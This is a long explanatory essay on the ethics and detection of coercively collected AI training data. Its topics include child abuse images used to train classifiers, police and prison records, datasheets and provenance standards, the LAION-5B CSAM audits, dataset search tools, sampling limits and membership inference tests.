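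Lord Bingham's test suits training data better than the majority's because the developer can question its supplier and the people on the tapes usually cannot. Editors applied something like his test when they retracted papers on Uyghur and Tibetan DNA because consent was missing or doubtful, without proof that anyone had used force.

### Software that looks for abused children

Police forces, universities and companies use images of child sexual abuse seized from offenders to develop software that finds more such images. The children could not consent to the abuse or to the pictures. This is some of the worst coercively collected data, but using it also has some of the strongest justifications.

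Police can find copies of a known image without AI. They compute a hash, a short code that identifies the file, and platforms check uploaded files against a list of these hashes. An image that police have never seen isn't on the list, so to find new images, developers train a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an image is to show abuse. *Survivor Perspectives on Institutional Use of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ballin, Humphries and colleagues, 2025) reports that seized material is becoming a key resource for this work. Most outside developers neither see nor hold the images, which stay in police custody.

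The benefits go largely to victims. Each new viewing can harm the person in the picture, so software that stops an image from circulating helps that person directly, and it may lead police to a child who is still being abused. It can also spare officers from looking at thousands of such images, work that traumatises many of them. The argument that use invites more coercion is weak here, because offenders gain nothing when police train software on files taken from their computers.

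The software's benefits are less certain. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *New study examines intersection of artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* found that many AI tools in this field were not fit for purpose and called for strict evaluation before anyone adopts them. Ballin and colleagues add that nobody independently checks most of the accuracy figures companies publish, although policymakers often rely on them. The software's purpose doesn't justify training on these images if the resulting classifier barely works.

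Institutions have rarely asked survivors what they think. Ballin and colleagues searched the literature and found no substantial research on how survivors regard the full range of official uses. They quote a lawyer for abused children who said that several clients would have welcomed police using their images to track down abusers. The lawyer said that consulting these clients would have given them "a sense of control", which the abuse had taken away. In a report on survivors' experiences, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection recommends combining classifiers with human moderators to catch unknown images. This recommendation shows support for the software, but it doesn't amount to permission to train on a particular person's pictures.

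Other survivors are less comfortable. Researchers at Monash University and the charity Bravehearts interviewed 13 survivors and 11 professionals, and received 87 anonymous survey responses. Monash's *Handle with care* quotes a joint statement by participants that even lawful use of the material "can feel like a continuation of the original harm". Some wanted to be told about such uses and others did not. The study is too small to show how many survivors hold each view, but it is enough to show that not all of them approve just because the cause is good.

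Asking every survivor would itself cause harm. Some adults do not know that pictures of their abuse exist, and one theoretical analysis that Ballin and colleagues cite concludes that telling them would probably do more harm than good. The Monash study instead proposes lasting victim impact statements and a scheme in which survivors choose whether to receive notifications. A similar scheme could let survivors who already know about the pictures refuse their use in training. This would leave out people who do not know, but it would be better than asking nobody.

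### How far consented pictures can replace the abuse images

In 2022 the AiLECS Lab, which Monash University runs with the Australian Federal Police, tried to collect part of the training data with consent. Its project, My Pictures Matter, asked adults to send in photographs of themselves as children. iTnews' *AFP, Monash Uni crowdsource images to train AI to detect child abuse* gives the target as at least 100,000 pictures in six months. Besides the pictures, the only identifying information the lab asked for was an email address, which it stored separately.

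The police could have copied millions of children's photographs from the web, but Deputy Commissioner Lesa Gale told the Port Stephens Examiner that they did not want to, because the children had not agreed to anyone uploading the pictures or using them for research. For the same reason, the project asked adults for pictures of themselves as children rather than pictures of their own children. Contributors can later withdraw a picture from the dataset, although a model may already have learned from it.

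Monash University's *Crowdsourcing to combat child abuse* explains that happy childhood photographs would train models to recognise children in safe situations, which would help to identify unsafe ones. The photographs cannot teach a model what abuse looks like, but a developer could combine such a model with another that detects sexual content and flag any image that triggers both. Neither model would need abuse images for training, though someone would still have to test the combination on real ones to learn what it misses.

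Adult pornography may be an incomplete substitute for abuse images when training the part that detects sexual content, and it may not have been shared with consent either. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), which used material labelled by experts at a Polish public agency, accepts that some of what a model learns from adult pornography transfers to abuse images. Its researchers believe that a model does not learn everything it needs from adult pornography, but they did not measure the gap. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes a way to check whether someone has adapted an image model to produce abuse images without making the model produce any. The researchers never handled abuse images, but they concede that the adult pictures they collected from the internet may include some that the people shown never agreed to share.

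*Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) took another approach, training models on information about files instead of their contents. It reported a false positive rate of 0.005 on data unlike the training set. At that rate, scanning a million innocent files would produce 5,000 false alarms, so the method may suit police searching a suspect's hard drive better than a platform scanning everyone's uploads.

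The substitutes therefore reduce the need for abuse images but don't eliminate it. Police and developers can use childhood pictures shared with consent to teach a model what children look like, and use abuse images only for the final tests and for what the model can't learn from other data.

### Records of repression

Files that a repressive state made about its victims can later help those victims. Suppose a defector smuggles out thousands of photographs of people who died in a government's prisons. Face recognition software could compare them with pictures from families, and some of those families could learn what happened to a missing son. Prosecutors could use the same photographs against the officials who ran the prisons.

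The exception in Article 15 follows similar reasoning. A court trying an accused torturer may hear the victim's statement to show that the torturer extracted it, but not to show that it is true. The first draft of the article had no exception. The drafters added a narrow one to strengthen the deterrent, and rejected an attempt to allow unlimited use of such statements against the accused.

Most of this work requires searching the records, not training a model on them. The investigators can run existing face recognition software on the photographs without training it further. Training may help with some tasks, such as reading one clerk's handwriting across a million index cards, and a model built for that purpose can stay inside the archive. A company that offers to digitise the files for free in exchange for training its general products on them is asking for more than the families' search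 requires.

### The conditions for limited use

People who would allow some use of tainted data set broadly similar conditions. The need must be grave, and properly collected data must be unable to meet it. Kirkwood adds that an oppressor's data must offer a large marginal benefit, and suggests that this benefit should go to the people the data came from, their descendants or their wider community. The American Medical Association's rule and several ethicists who write about Nazi data require openness about the source. The incentive argument implies that the collector must not gain, and the survivors propose that victims should have some say.

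A classifier trained on seized abuse images inside police custody meets most of these conditions. Abused children need help urgently, substitutes only partly work, and the offenders get nothing. It does least well at giving survivors a say, which police could improve by keeping a register of refusals. Police should also have to show, on an independent test, that the abuse images made the classifier noticeably better than one trained on the substitutes.

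Securus's call-monitoring model fails on nearly every count. The company still records prisoners' calls, profits from the recordings, and uses the model on the same population that supplied them. It could answer that real talk of crime is hard to get from volunteers, and that stopping violence in prisons protects prisoners too. That answer would be stronger if the company had published a case that the new models uncovered, or a comparison with a model trained on actors' scripted calls. Even then, prisoners would have had no say and the company would still profit from their captivity. A captioning model for deaf prisoners, trained on the same calls and provided free, would be easier to defend.

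## What provenance records can and cannot show

Applying conditions like these requires knowing where a dataset came from. The first place to look is its provenance record, which describes the data's source, who collected it, how and on what terms, and who has handled it since. The people who made the dataset usually write the record themselves, and developers read it when deciding whether to train on the data.

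The best-known kind of record is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Makers of electronic components publish a sheet for each part with its operating limits and test results, and Gebru and colleagues wanted the same for every dataset. Their datasheet asks about fifty questions, from why someone made the dataset to who will maintain it.

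Most of the questions that bear on coercion concern collection. They cover who collected the data, how the project paid them, and whether they got it from the people it describes or from a third party. They also cover whether anyone notified those people, whether they consented and can withdraw later, and whether an ethics board reviewed the work. The dataset's creators should reproduce the exact wording of the notice and consent request that people saw. Other questions cover who funded the work and whether the data includes private communications, ethnic origin or criminal history.

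Gebru and colleagues tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped together, so the researchers spread them through the final list. They also worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. After lawyers commented, the researchers stopped asking outright whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

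Gebru and colleagues filled in an example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 collection of 13,233 photographs from news websites. They wrote "Unknown" under ethics review. They answered "No" to the question about consent, explaining that the pictures were already public. These answers are more useful to a developer than a vague yes. But even this careful datasheet gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet is not meant to verify or prove what a dataset contains.

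### A datasheet for police photographs

Suppose a provincial police bureau gives a university laboratory 40,000 photographs of 8,000 people from an ethnic minority, and the laboratory publishes them for training face recognition software. Here is a datasheet for the dataset, first as the laboratory might fill it in and then as a sceptic who knows the region might.

| Question | The laboratory's answer | The sceptic's answer |
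|---|---|---|
| Who collected the photographs? | Our laboratory, with technical support from the provincial police bureau. | Police officers took every photograph. The laboratory received a hard drive. |
| Did anyone notify the people shown? | Yes. Every identity card office displayed a notice. | The notice was about identity cards. It did not mention research or face recognition. |
| Did they consent? | Yes. All 8,000 signed a written form. | A police officer handed them the form, and they needed the card to travel. |
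| Can they withdraw? | Yes, by writing to the police bureau. | Only by telling the police that they object. Nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded. |
| Did an ethics board review the work? | Yes. The police academy's ethics committee approved it. | The committee belongs to the same ministry as the bureau, and it gave approval after the photography had begun. |
| Does the data reveal anything sensitive? | It includes each person's ethnic group, from official records. | The labels let a developer train software to pick out the minority. |

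All the laboratory's answers could be true, except perhaps the first. Its answers about notice and consent hide the coercion, even though those questions seem the most relevant. A developer who looked only for a "yes" and a signed form would approve the dataset. The useful clues are the police bureau's name, the address for withdrawals, the ethics committee's employer and the ethnic labels. The laboratory would probably give these freely, because it sees nothing wrong with them.

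Asking for the exact wording helps here because the notice concerned only identity cards. It would not help if the form promised that anyone could refuse without penalty but the officer's presence suggested otherwise. Gebru and colleagues' list has no question about how many people refused, and one would be worth adding. If 8,000 people were free to refuse and none did, the laboratory should have to explain why.

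The sceptic's answers need evidence too. They would have to come from sources outside the datasheet, such as former residents or United Nations reports, and some might be wrong.

The retracted *BMC Public Health* study of Uyghurs in Tumshuk had a record much like the laboratory's. The researchers interviewed 1,019 people in 2021, declared that all of them had given written informed consent, and named a hospital ethics committee that had approved the study. The Uyghur Human Rights Project points out that the hospital's university operates under the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, the sanctioned organisation that also controls Tumshuk. The journal said it retracted the study because the researchers had not obtained proper approval before they began recruiting, which an editor can check from the dates on documents. Even if every signature on the consent forms was genuine, the forms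 would not show whether the people who signed them could have refused.

### Machine-readable records and industry standards

Datasheets are still the usual recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises registries not to admit any training dataset without one. But a developer who combines five hundred datasets is unlikely to read all their datasheets. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) also argues that datasheets are hard for software to process because they are mostly free text.

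*Croissant* (2024) describes a format that puts a dataset's name, description, version and other details into labelled fields, using a vocabulary that search engines already process. Jain and colleagues extend it with fields for how people collected and labelled the data and what sensitive information it contains. A developer could then search thousands of records for, say, every dataset that includes biometric data.

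*Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a tool that generates these records, but the tool includes the responsible-AI fields only when the user supplies them. Software can work out a photograph's size and format from the file, but not whether the person in the photograph agreed to anything.

Large companies have developed their own standards. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 19 Fortune 500 companies belong to the Data & Trust Alliance, which proposed eight standards. Its *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) cover a dataset's source, legal rights, privacy protections, date, type, method of generation, intended use and lineage (the earlier data it derives from). The trade site CMS Critic reports that version 1.0.0 improved how a record presents the consent wording people saw. That could expose cases like the identity card notice, where people agreed to something else.

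In 2025 the standards body OASIS set up a committee to develop these standards further. OASIS's *Technical Committee Charter* lists Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat among the supporters, along with the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic surveillance for the US government. As evidence that the standards work, the charter cites a test at IBM in which the time needed to clear data for use fell by 58% for third-party data and 62% for IBM's own. Faster clearance is a good reason for a company to adopt the standards, but a dataset of coerced photographs could be cleared faster too, so the test doesn't show that the standards help detect coercion.

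### What signing a file proves

Publishers can also sign a dataset and its record cryptographically. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short code derived from the contents of the dataset and record, and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. If someone has since changed a single pixel of an image or a single word of the record, the hash will be different and the check will fail.

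Suppose the police bureau signs a record stating that all 8,000 people consented. A valid signature shows that someone with the bureau's key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the people consented, and buyers may trust a false record more because its signature is valid.

Signing is more useful for proving that the police were involved. The bureau would find it hard to deny later that it had supplied the photographs, and a reseller could not delete the bureau's name from the record without invalidating the signature. But the reseller could discard both the record and the signature and publish the photographs under a new name. Signatures prevent this only if buyers refuse unsigned data.

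### How details disappear when people copy datasets

Provenance records can be lost without anyone being dishonest. One team might publish a dataset, another might convert it and merge it with hundreds of others, and a third might rename the collection and upload it to a different site. Each team copies the data but may not copy the documents that came with it. If each step preserved the notes on consent 70% of the time, only about a third of datasets would still have them after three steps.

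The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has measured how often this happens to licences, the terms on which a dataset's creators let others use it. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), examined 1,858 text datasets from 44 widely used collections, with 467 of the datasets coming from a single collection. Three popular websites, GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The researchers reduced this to 30% by tracing each dataset back to its creators by hand. They also found that the original sources of the text were often lost or not well known after several rounds of repackaging, and volunteers went through about 500 academic papers to identify them.

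The licence information on the three sites was too permissive for 29%, 27% and 16% of the datasets respectively. These figures partly reflect missing information, because a blank counts as more permissive than a restriction. But many datasets were also mislabelled. The creators of 432 datasets had allowed only non-commercial or academic use, and Hugging Face listed 122 of these, or 28%, as open to commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the licence for a project's code for the one covering its data.

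The Initiative's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covers 3,916 public datasets (3,717 text, 95 speech and 104 video). It compares each dataset's licence with the terms of the websites or models that its contents came from. The sources restricted commercial use, but the dataset's licence was permissive or missing, for 79% of the text tokens, 55% of the hours of speech and 65% of the hours of video. One reason is that about 70% of the speech and video came from YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders to crawl it. The researchers found no licence for 19% of the text datasets, 14% of the speech datasets and 36% of the video datasets.

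Neither audit measured consent. A licence concerns the rights of whoever claims to own a recording, not those of the person speaking, and a police force could attach a clear licence to its wiretaps. The audits are still relevant because if people this often lose or miscopy a licence, which is often a single line that company lawyers ask about, they probably lose the details of a consent procedure at least as often. The audits also cover only public datasets, so they could not have found Unit 8200's intercepts or Securus's recordings.

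### What companies disclose about their training data

The provenance of a company's private training data is usually even harder to establish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large AI developers on 100 pieces of information they could publish. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements, and settled the rest by discussion.

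Twelve of the items concern how a company acquired its training data, and the average score on these was 31%. On five items about the data itself, such as its size and languages, the average was 15%, and eight companies scored zero. IBM received full marks on both groups, so this level of disclosure is possible. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage other companies from being as open. The average score across all 100 items fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the two years are not directly comparable because 55 of the items were new and the researchers had made others stricter.

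Readers could learn little about coercion even from a perfect score. For most kinds of data, the index requires companies to disclose only their five largest sources, and a set of prison recordings could easily fall outside those five. One item covers how a company informs its own users that it trains on their data, but none covers whether the people in public or licensed datasets consented. Laws that require summaries of training data may push companies to publish more, but a list of sources can still omit how each one was collected.

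The index also covers only companies' flagship models. AI21 Labs scored 92% on data acquisition for its Jamba model. That score does not cover the Israeli army's language model, which some of the company's employees worked on during reserve duty.

### Checking for warning signs automatically

Records that cannot prove consent can still contain reasons to doubt it. The Uyghur Human Rights Project wants journal editors to ask whether the authors or their institutions are under human rights sanctions, and whether United Nations reporting is consistent with the claim that participants could consent freely. It also wants them to ask whether the country respects scientific freedom and, for research in China, what protected the study from state censorship and intimidation. Software could answer the sanctions question by comparing names with published lists, but the other questions need more judgement.

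The records don't have to be neatly formatted for this to work. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) describes using language models to extract details such as contributors and funding from ordinary documentation. A similar program could flag any dataset with a police force, prison or interior ministry among its contributors. It could also flag data from places with known repression, since the location tags that OASIS plans would include political boundaries. Such a program would flag the invented police dataset for several reasons, even though its creators answered "yes" to every question about consent.

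Suppose a repository holds 10,000 datasets, 20 of them collected through coercion, and the program flags 16 of those 20 along with 2% of the rest. Someone would have to review about 216 datasets instead of 10,000. Only about 7% of the flagged datasets would have been collected through coercion, so a flag should lead to questions for the supplier, not automatic deletion.

Some geneticists would object even to asking these questions. Dennis McNevin, a co-author of a paper Yves Moreau challenged, says it is "not unusual" for police to help with forensic population genetics. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, the publisher MDPI found no ethical flaws in seven papers Moreau had questioned, although one had several authors who worked for an academy within China's Ministry of Justice. McNevin is probably right that police involvement is common, since the research exists largely for police use. But police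 involvement matters more where people cannot safely refuse the police, so a program should give most weight to combinations of signs, such as a police co-author and samples from a minority under mass surveillance.

How much doubt should be enough to exclude data is a separate question. In 2023, advisers to the International Society for Forensic Genetics suggested that database curators decide case by case and discard data when there is a high chance that informed consent was missing. Pesquisa FAPESP notes that discarding data reduces the representation of ethnic minorities in the databases.

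Automatic checks will also become less effective once suppliers know about them. If repositories began rejecting datasets that list police contributors, a police bureau could leave its name off. Treating every blank field as suspicious would not solve this, because many honest suppliers also leave fields blank. A repository could refuse new datasets until the supplier answers every question about how the data was collected. A supplier with something to hide would then have to lie, and to catch the lie, someone would have to compare the record with the dataset or find the people in it and ask them.

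## Finding coerced data by examining the dataset itself

A dataset audit examines a dataset's contents directly, so it does not depend on the supplier's honesty. A supplier can leave a police bureau's name off a datasheet, but the police photographs are still in the collection. But a photograph rarely shows how the photographer obtained it. Auditors do best when they already have something to compare the dataset with, and their most experience with such comparisons comes from searching for images of child sexual abuse.

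### Matching files against a list

Police and child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images. An exact hash matches only identical copies. A perceptual hash summarises what an image looks like, so a resized copy gets a similar hash. Software counts two images as a match if their perceptual hashes differ by less than a set threshold. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but produces more false matches.

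In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) used both kinds of hash to search LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The dataset contains captions and links for more than five billion web images, but not the images themselves. Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explained the search in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

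Thiel sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images, so nobody at Stanford had to download or look at the images. The service accepted about five requests a second, so checking the whole dataset would have taken more than 30 years. Thiel therefore started with the images that LAION's own software had scored as most likely to be pornographic.

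The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches and discarded mistakes. Thiel then looked for each confirmed image's nearest neighbours, the images whose content a model represents with the most similar numbers, and sent those to PhotoDNA too. The checking mattered because an image wrongly confirmed as abuse would have led the next round to harmless images like it. He also used a classifier to look for abuse images that were not on any list, and compared exact hashes from a US child protection centre with hashes already stored in the dataset.

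The search covered more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the search found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, so models may have trained on images that he could no longer examine. His gut feeling was that the true total might be two to five times what he had found.

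LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, disagrees. It withdrew LAION-5B and compared it with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with Thiel's list. Because it had computed exact hashes of the images in early 2023, it could check even those that had since gone offline. LAION (2024) reports removing 2,236 links and argues that this refutes claims that there were many thousands.

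The figure is an upper limit only for exact copies of images on those lists. A resized copy would not have matched, nor would an image that nobody had reported. The number of matches also depended heavily on the list used. The Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million hashes produced 18 matches, while the Canadian centre's 14 million produced 1,129. Thiel's list had only 3,114 hashes but produced 1,714 matches, because he had compiled it by searching this dataset.

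Removing only the links to abuse images would have let anyone find those links by comparing the old and new versions of the dataset. LAION therefore removed about 65 million entries from the new version, Re-LAION-5B, including many with suspicious captions and high pornography scores. As a result, only about one missing link in 29,000 is among the 2,236.

Large developers now run similar searches on their private data. Amazon sent most of the more than one million AI-related reports that the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received in 2025, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon removed the material before training. It had set its matching loosely to avoid missing anything, which it said produced many false positives. Matching identifies known files but doesn't show how they reached the dataset, and Amazon could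 not say where these files came from. The centre said it could do nothing with the reports.

Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic say they search their training data for abuse images too. If somebody gave them a list of photographs from a repressive state's police files, they could search for those with much the same software.

### Searching for a phrase

For transcripts and private messages, an auditor can search for a distinctive phrase. Reading trillions of words for every search would be too slow, so engineers build an index first. One kind, called a suffix array, lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. All occurrences of "transferred from Block C" are then next to each other in the list. To find them, the program checks the middle of the list, determines which half contains the phrase, and repeats the process on that half, which takes about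 forty steps for a trillion positions.

These indexes are usually several times as large as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a compressed index that is 44% of the text's size. Indexing 46 terabytes from two well-known training collections and three early-2025 web crawls took the equivalent of 50 days on one large computer. The index can count how often a short phrase appears in under half a second, and anyone can search it through a public website.

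An auditor should search for something rare, such as a case number, because an ordinary sentence could have come from many other sources. An auditor who has a whole leaked document could also use a method that Xu and colleagues used to find exam questions in training text. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and counted how many appeared in the collection. They called a question "clean" if fewer than 20% of its pieces appeared and "dirty" if at least 80% did. A long transcript would still score highly if someone had changed a few names, but a translation or a second transcription of the same call might score close to zero.

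An auditor can also start from what a model writes. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for the Olmo language models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes all their training data. The tool finds the longest runs of words in an answer that also appear word for word in the 4.6 trillion tokens of training text. It keeps the most unusual runs, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds. If Olmo produced what looked like a line from a police interrogation, a user could open the matching document and often find the web page it came from.

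Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The tool can also miss the real source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with its variable names replaced. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the tool ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because every new name interrupted the match. Replacing the names in prisoners' calls would probably have the same effect.

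Influence functions can help when a model's answer doesn't repeat the wording of its training data. They estimate how much a training document shaped a given answer. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers using them to trace where Olmo's social reasoning came from. These estimates are more relevant than matching text to judging how much a developer gained from coerced data. However, they require a great deal of computing, and Liu and colleagues considered them impractical for trillions of tokens.

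### Looking for people and their documents

Suppose a family wants to know whether a missing son's photograph is in a dataset. Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. Speaker recognition does the same with voices. Among 8,000 police photographs, the family could check the closest matches by eye. Among 100 million faces, software that wrongly matches one pair in a million would return about 100 strangers. The number could be much higher for some ethnic groups, because NIST found that error rates differ between groups. Even a correct match would not prove that the photograph was taken under coercion, since the son might have posted it himself.

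The software also has to detect that an image contains a face. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion images and captions. CommonPool's makers had run a face detector over the dataset so that the download program could blur any faces it found. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 random samples. It reported faces in 1,445 images where the first had found none, and human reviewers confirmed real human faces in 854 of them. For the whole dataset, this implies that the first detector missed faces in 100 million to 119 million images.

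They also looked for personal documents in a random sample of 12.8 million entries, a thousandth of the dataset. Software extracted text from the images, and a detector flagged names, addresses and identity numbers. The detector often mistook random strings of digits for account numbers, so people checked flagged items before counting them. They found passports, driving licences, credit cards and birth certificates.

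A keyword search for CVs and cover letters produced 3,634 images that could still be downloaded. Only 805 showed legible documents that did not look fake. The researchers matched 168 of these to a real person's online profile or news coverage, requiring at least three shared details such as a job title or university. They estimate that the whole dataset contains at least 136,000 such images. The figure is a minimum partly because the text searches focused on English and could easily have missed an identity card in Uyghur or Tibetan.

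*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, October 2026) is the best audit of detectors themselves. It examined 400,000 scanned pages that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Developers have used these pages for years to train and test software that sorts documents. A team read the pages by hand and found sensitive personal details on 15,956 of them, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. Many came from the personnel files of people who could not have expected anyone to train AI on them.

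Larson and Leach then compared four commercial and free detectors with the human readers. On pages with a Social Security number, the best detector found 97% and the worst 70%. The readers recorded eleven kinds of sensitive information, seven of which none of the detectors could detect. Reading by hand was more thorough, but it exposed the details to more people, so the team did not send the pages to crowdworkers.

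Even a few missed images can matter. Cretu (2025) found that current detectors cannot remove every image of a child from a dataset. When few remained, people could still get the trained model to draw a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for abuse images, with only a few more attempts than usual.

### What a random sample can rule out

If no software can recognise what they are looking for, auditors can have people examine a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of the records is coerced. The chance that n random records include no coerced ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if n random records contain no coerced ones, auditors can be 95% confident that the coerced share of the dataset is below about 3/n.

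An auditor who examines 3,000 random records and finds no coerced ones can say that the coerced share is probably below 0.1%, but a dataset of ten million records could still contain almost 10,000 of them. The 1,008 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B were roughly one in 5.8 million, so an auditor would have needed about 17 million random images for a 95% chance of including even one. Thiel's targeted search was much more efficient than random sampling.

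Coerced records often arrive in a single batch from one police force or prison, and a random sample of the whole dataset can easily miss a small batch. If the dataset still has source labels, the auditor should examine a few records from every source instead.

The 3/n rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every coerced record they examine. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. If they recognise one in a hundred, finding none in 3,000 records rules out only a coerced share above 10%. For most coerced data, the recognition rate is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one half.

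### Why coercion rarely shows

A record usually does not show whether someone obtained it by coercion. A photograph that a police officer took of a woman who needed an identity card can look exactly like one she paid for at a photo shop. A transcript of a tapped call about collecting children from school reads like a transcript of any other call. Similarly, Hong and colleagues often could not tell whether an identity document on an image-hosting site came from a data breach or its owner had uploaded it.

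The format of a document can sometimes reveal its source. Lawyers' identification codes appear on 92% of the tobacco pages, and an auditor who knew the codes could use them to recognise the collection. If Securus uses a standard announcement that it is recording, an auditor could also search transcripts of prison calls for the wording. But a developer can remove the announcement by cutting the first ten seconds of every call. Larson and Leach themselves released versions of the tobacco pages without the codes, because models had been using the codes as a shortcut. Removing them makes the test of the models fairer, but it also removes the easiest evidence of where the pages came from.

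Protecting people's privacy can hide evidence too. When Larson and Leach replaced the sensitive details in 445 CVs with realistic invented ones, a classifier sorted every CV as before. The change makes the people in the files safer, but a former employee who searched for their own Social Security number would no longer find it. A developer could do the same to a police archive and keep nearly all of its value for training.

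If the data has no tell-tale format, an auditor needs a leaked copy of the original files or a list of records known to be coerced. Journalists and investigators sometimes obtain police files. Survivors know their own names and identity numbers, and exile organisations can collect photographs from families. Human Rights Watch's work on children's privacy is a partial precedent. The organisation gave LAION 399 links to images that might reveal children's private information. LAION says it could confirm this for only some of them, but it removed all the links that matched.

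A list of victims is dangerous to the people on it. Hashing the entries does little to protect phone numbers, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and a computer can hash them all and look for matches. Nobody can guess a photograph that way, but the police who took it have the original. If the police obtained an exile group's hashes, they could work out which photographs had leaked, then question the families or look for the officer who copied the photographs.

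It would be safer for the group to keep its list and have developers send it hashes of their datasets. At 16 bytes each, exact hashes of five billion images take up about 80 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. The group would still have to tell the developer which records to remove, but it could hide the real matches among many harmless records, as LAION did. Survivors should also be careful with public search tools, because typing an identity number into one reveals it to whoever runs the website. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tools like theirs can make personal information in training data easier to find, and a police force could use one to look up an informant.

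### Access to the data

All these methods require the dataset, or at least hashes or an index of it, and most leading developers do not provide any of these. LAION says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their training data closed, and that Meta and Mistral do the same for models whose weights anyone can download. Willison (2025) notes in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* that most models with downloadable weights do not come with their training data, but Olmo does.

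Auditors can examine only the datasets that developers share, so only those developers risk being embarrassed by an audit. Thiel notes that he could do his search only because LAION had been open, and he expects that other image models have the same problem to varying degrees. Hong and colleagues worry that audits like theirs may encourage companies to disclose even less.

A company could let outsiders search its training data without handing it over. Liu and colleagues say their tool would work for any model whose provider has the full training data, so a company could index its own collection and answer queries from survivors' groups. The groups would have to trust that the index was complete, especially when a search found nothing. An army that trains on its own intercepts is unlikely to allow even these searches, which would leave outsiders with only the finished model to test, if they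 could get access to it.

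## Testing a model for its training data with membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training set, based on how the model behaves on that record. Outsiders can try it if they can query the finished model. As with a search of the dataset itself, the tester needs a copy of the record and must already know that it was collected by coercion. An exile group may hold leaked police transcripts, but a prisoner usually has no transcript of their own calls.

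### From a low loss to a likelihood ratio

Training lowers a model's loss on the examples in its training set, so a model tends to predict those examples better than similar ones it never trained on. The simplest test picks a threshold, τ, and applies one rule to every record:

flag the record as used if loss(record) < τ

With a threshold of 3 bits per token, the test would flag a transcript with an average loss of 2.6 bits but not one with a loss of 3.4. However, loss also depends on how predictable a transcript is. Almost any model has a low loss on a call that consists of greetings and small talk, and a call full of unusual surnames can have a high loss even if the model was trained on it.

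In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs and tried the threshold rule on those and on 25,000 others. The rule was right 60% of the time overall. For the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. For the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right that the model had not trained on them. The rule was good at identifying photographs the model had not trained on, which is little help to someone who wants to show that a developer did use a record.

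Some tests correct for predictability with little computation. One subtracts a second model's loss on the same text. Another divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, a common compression library, since repetitive text compresses well.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced an approach that requires more computation. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the model under test. They chose each shadow model's training data, so they knew which records it had trained on. They then trained another model to tell from a shadow model's output whether a record had been in its training set, and applied that model to the output of the model under test. They tried this on classifiers that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from 10,000 purchase records. The median accuracy was 94% for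 Google's and 74% for Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

Carlini and colleagues used shadow models to judge each record by its own standard. In their likelihood-ratio test, the tester trains some shadow models with the record and some without it, notes the loss each one gives the record, and fits a bell curve to each group. The tester then computes

Λ = p(loss | trained with the record) / p(loss | trained without it)

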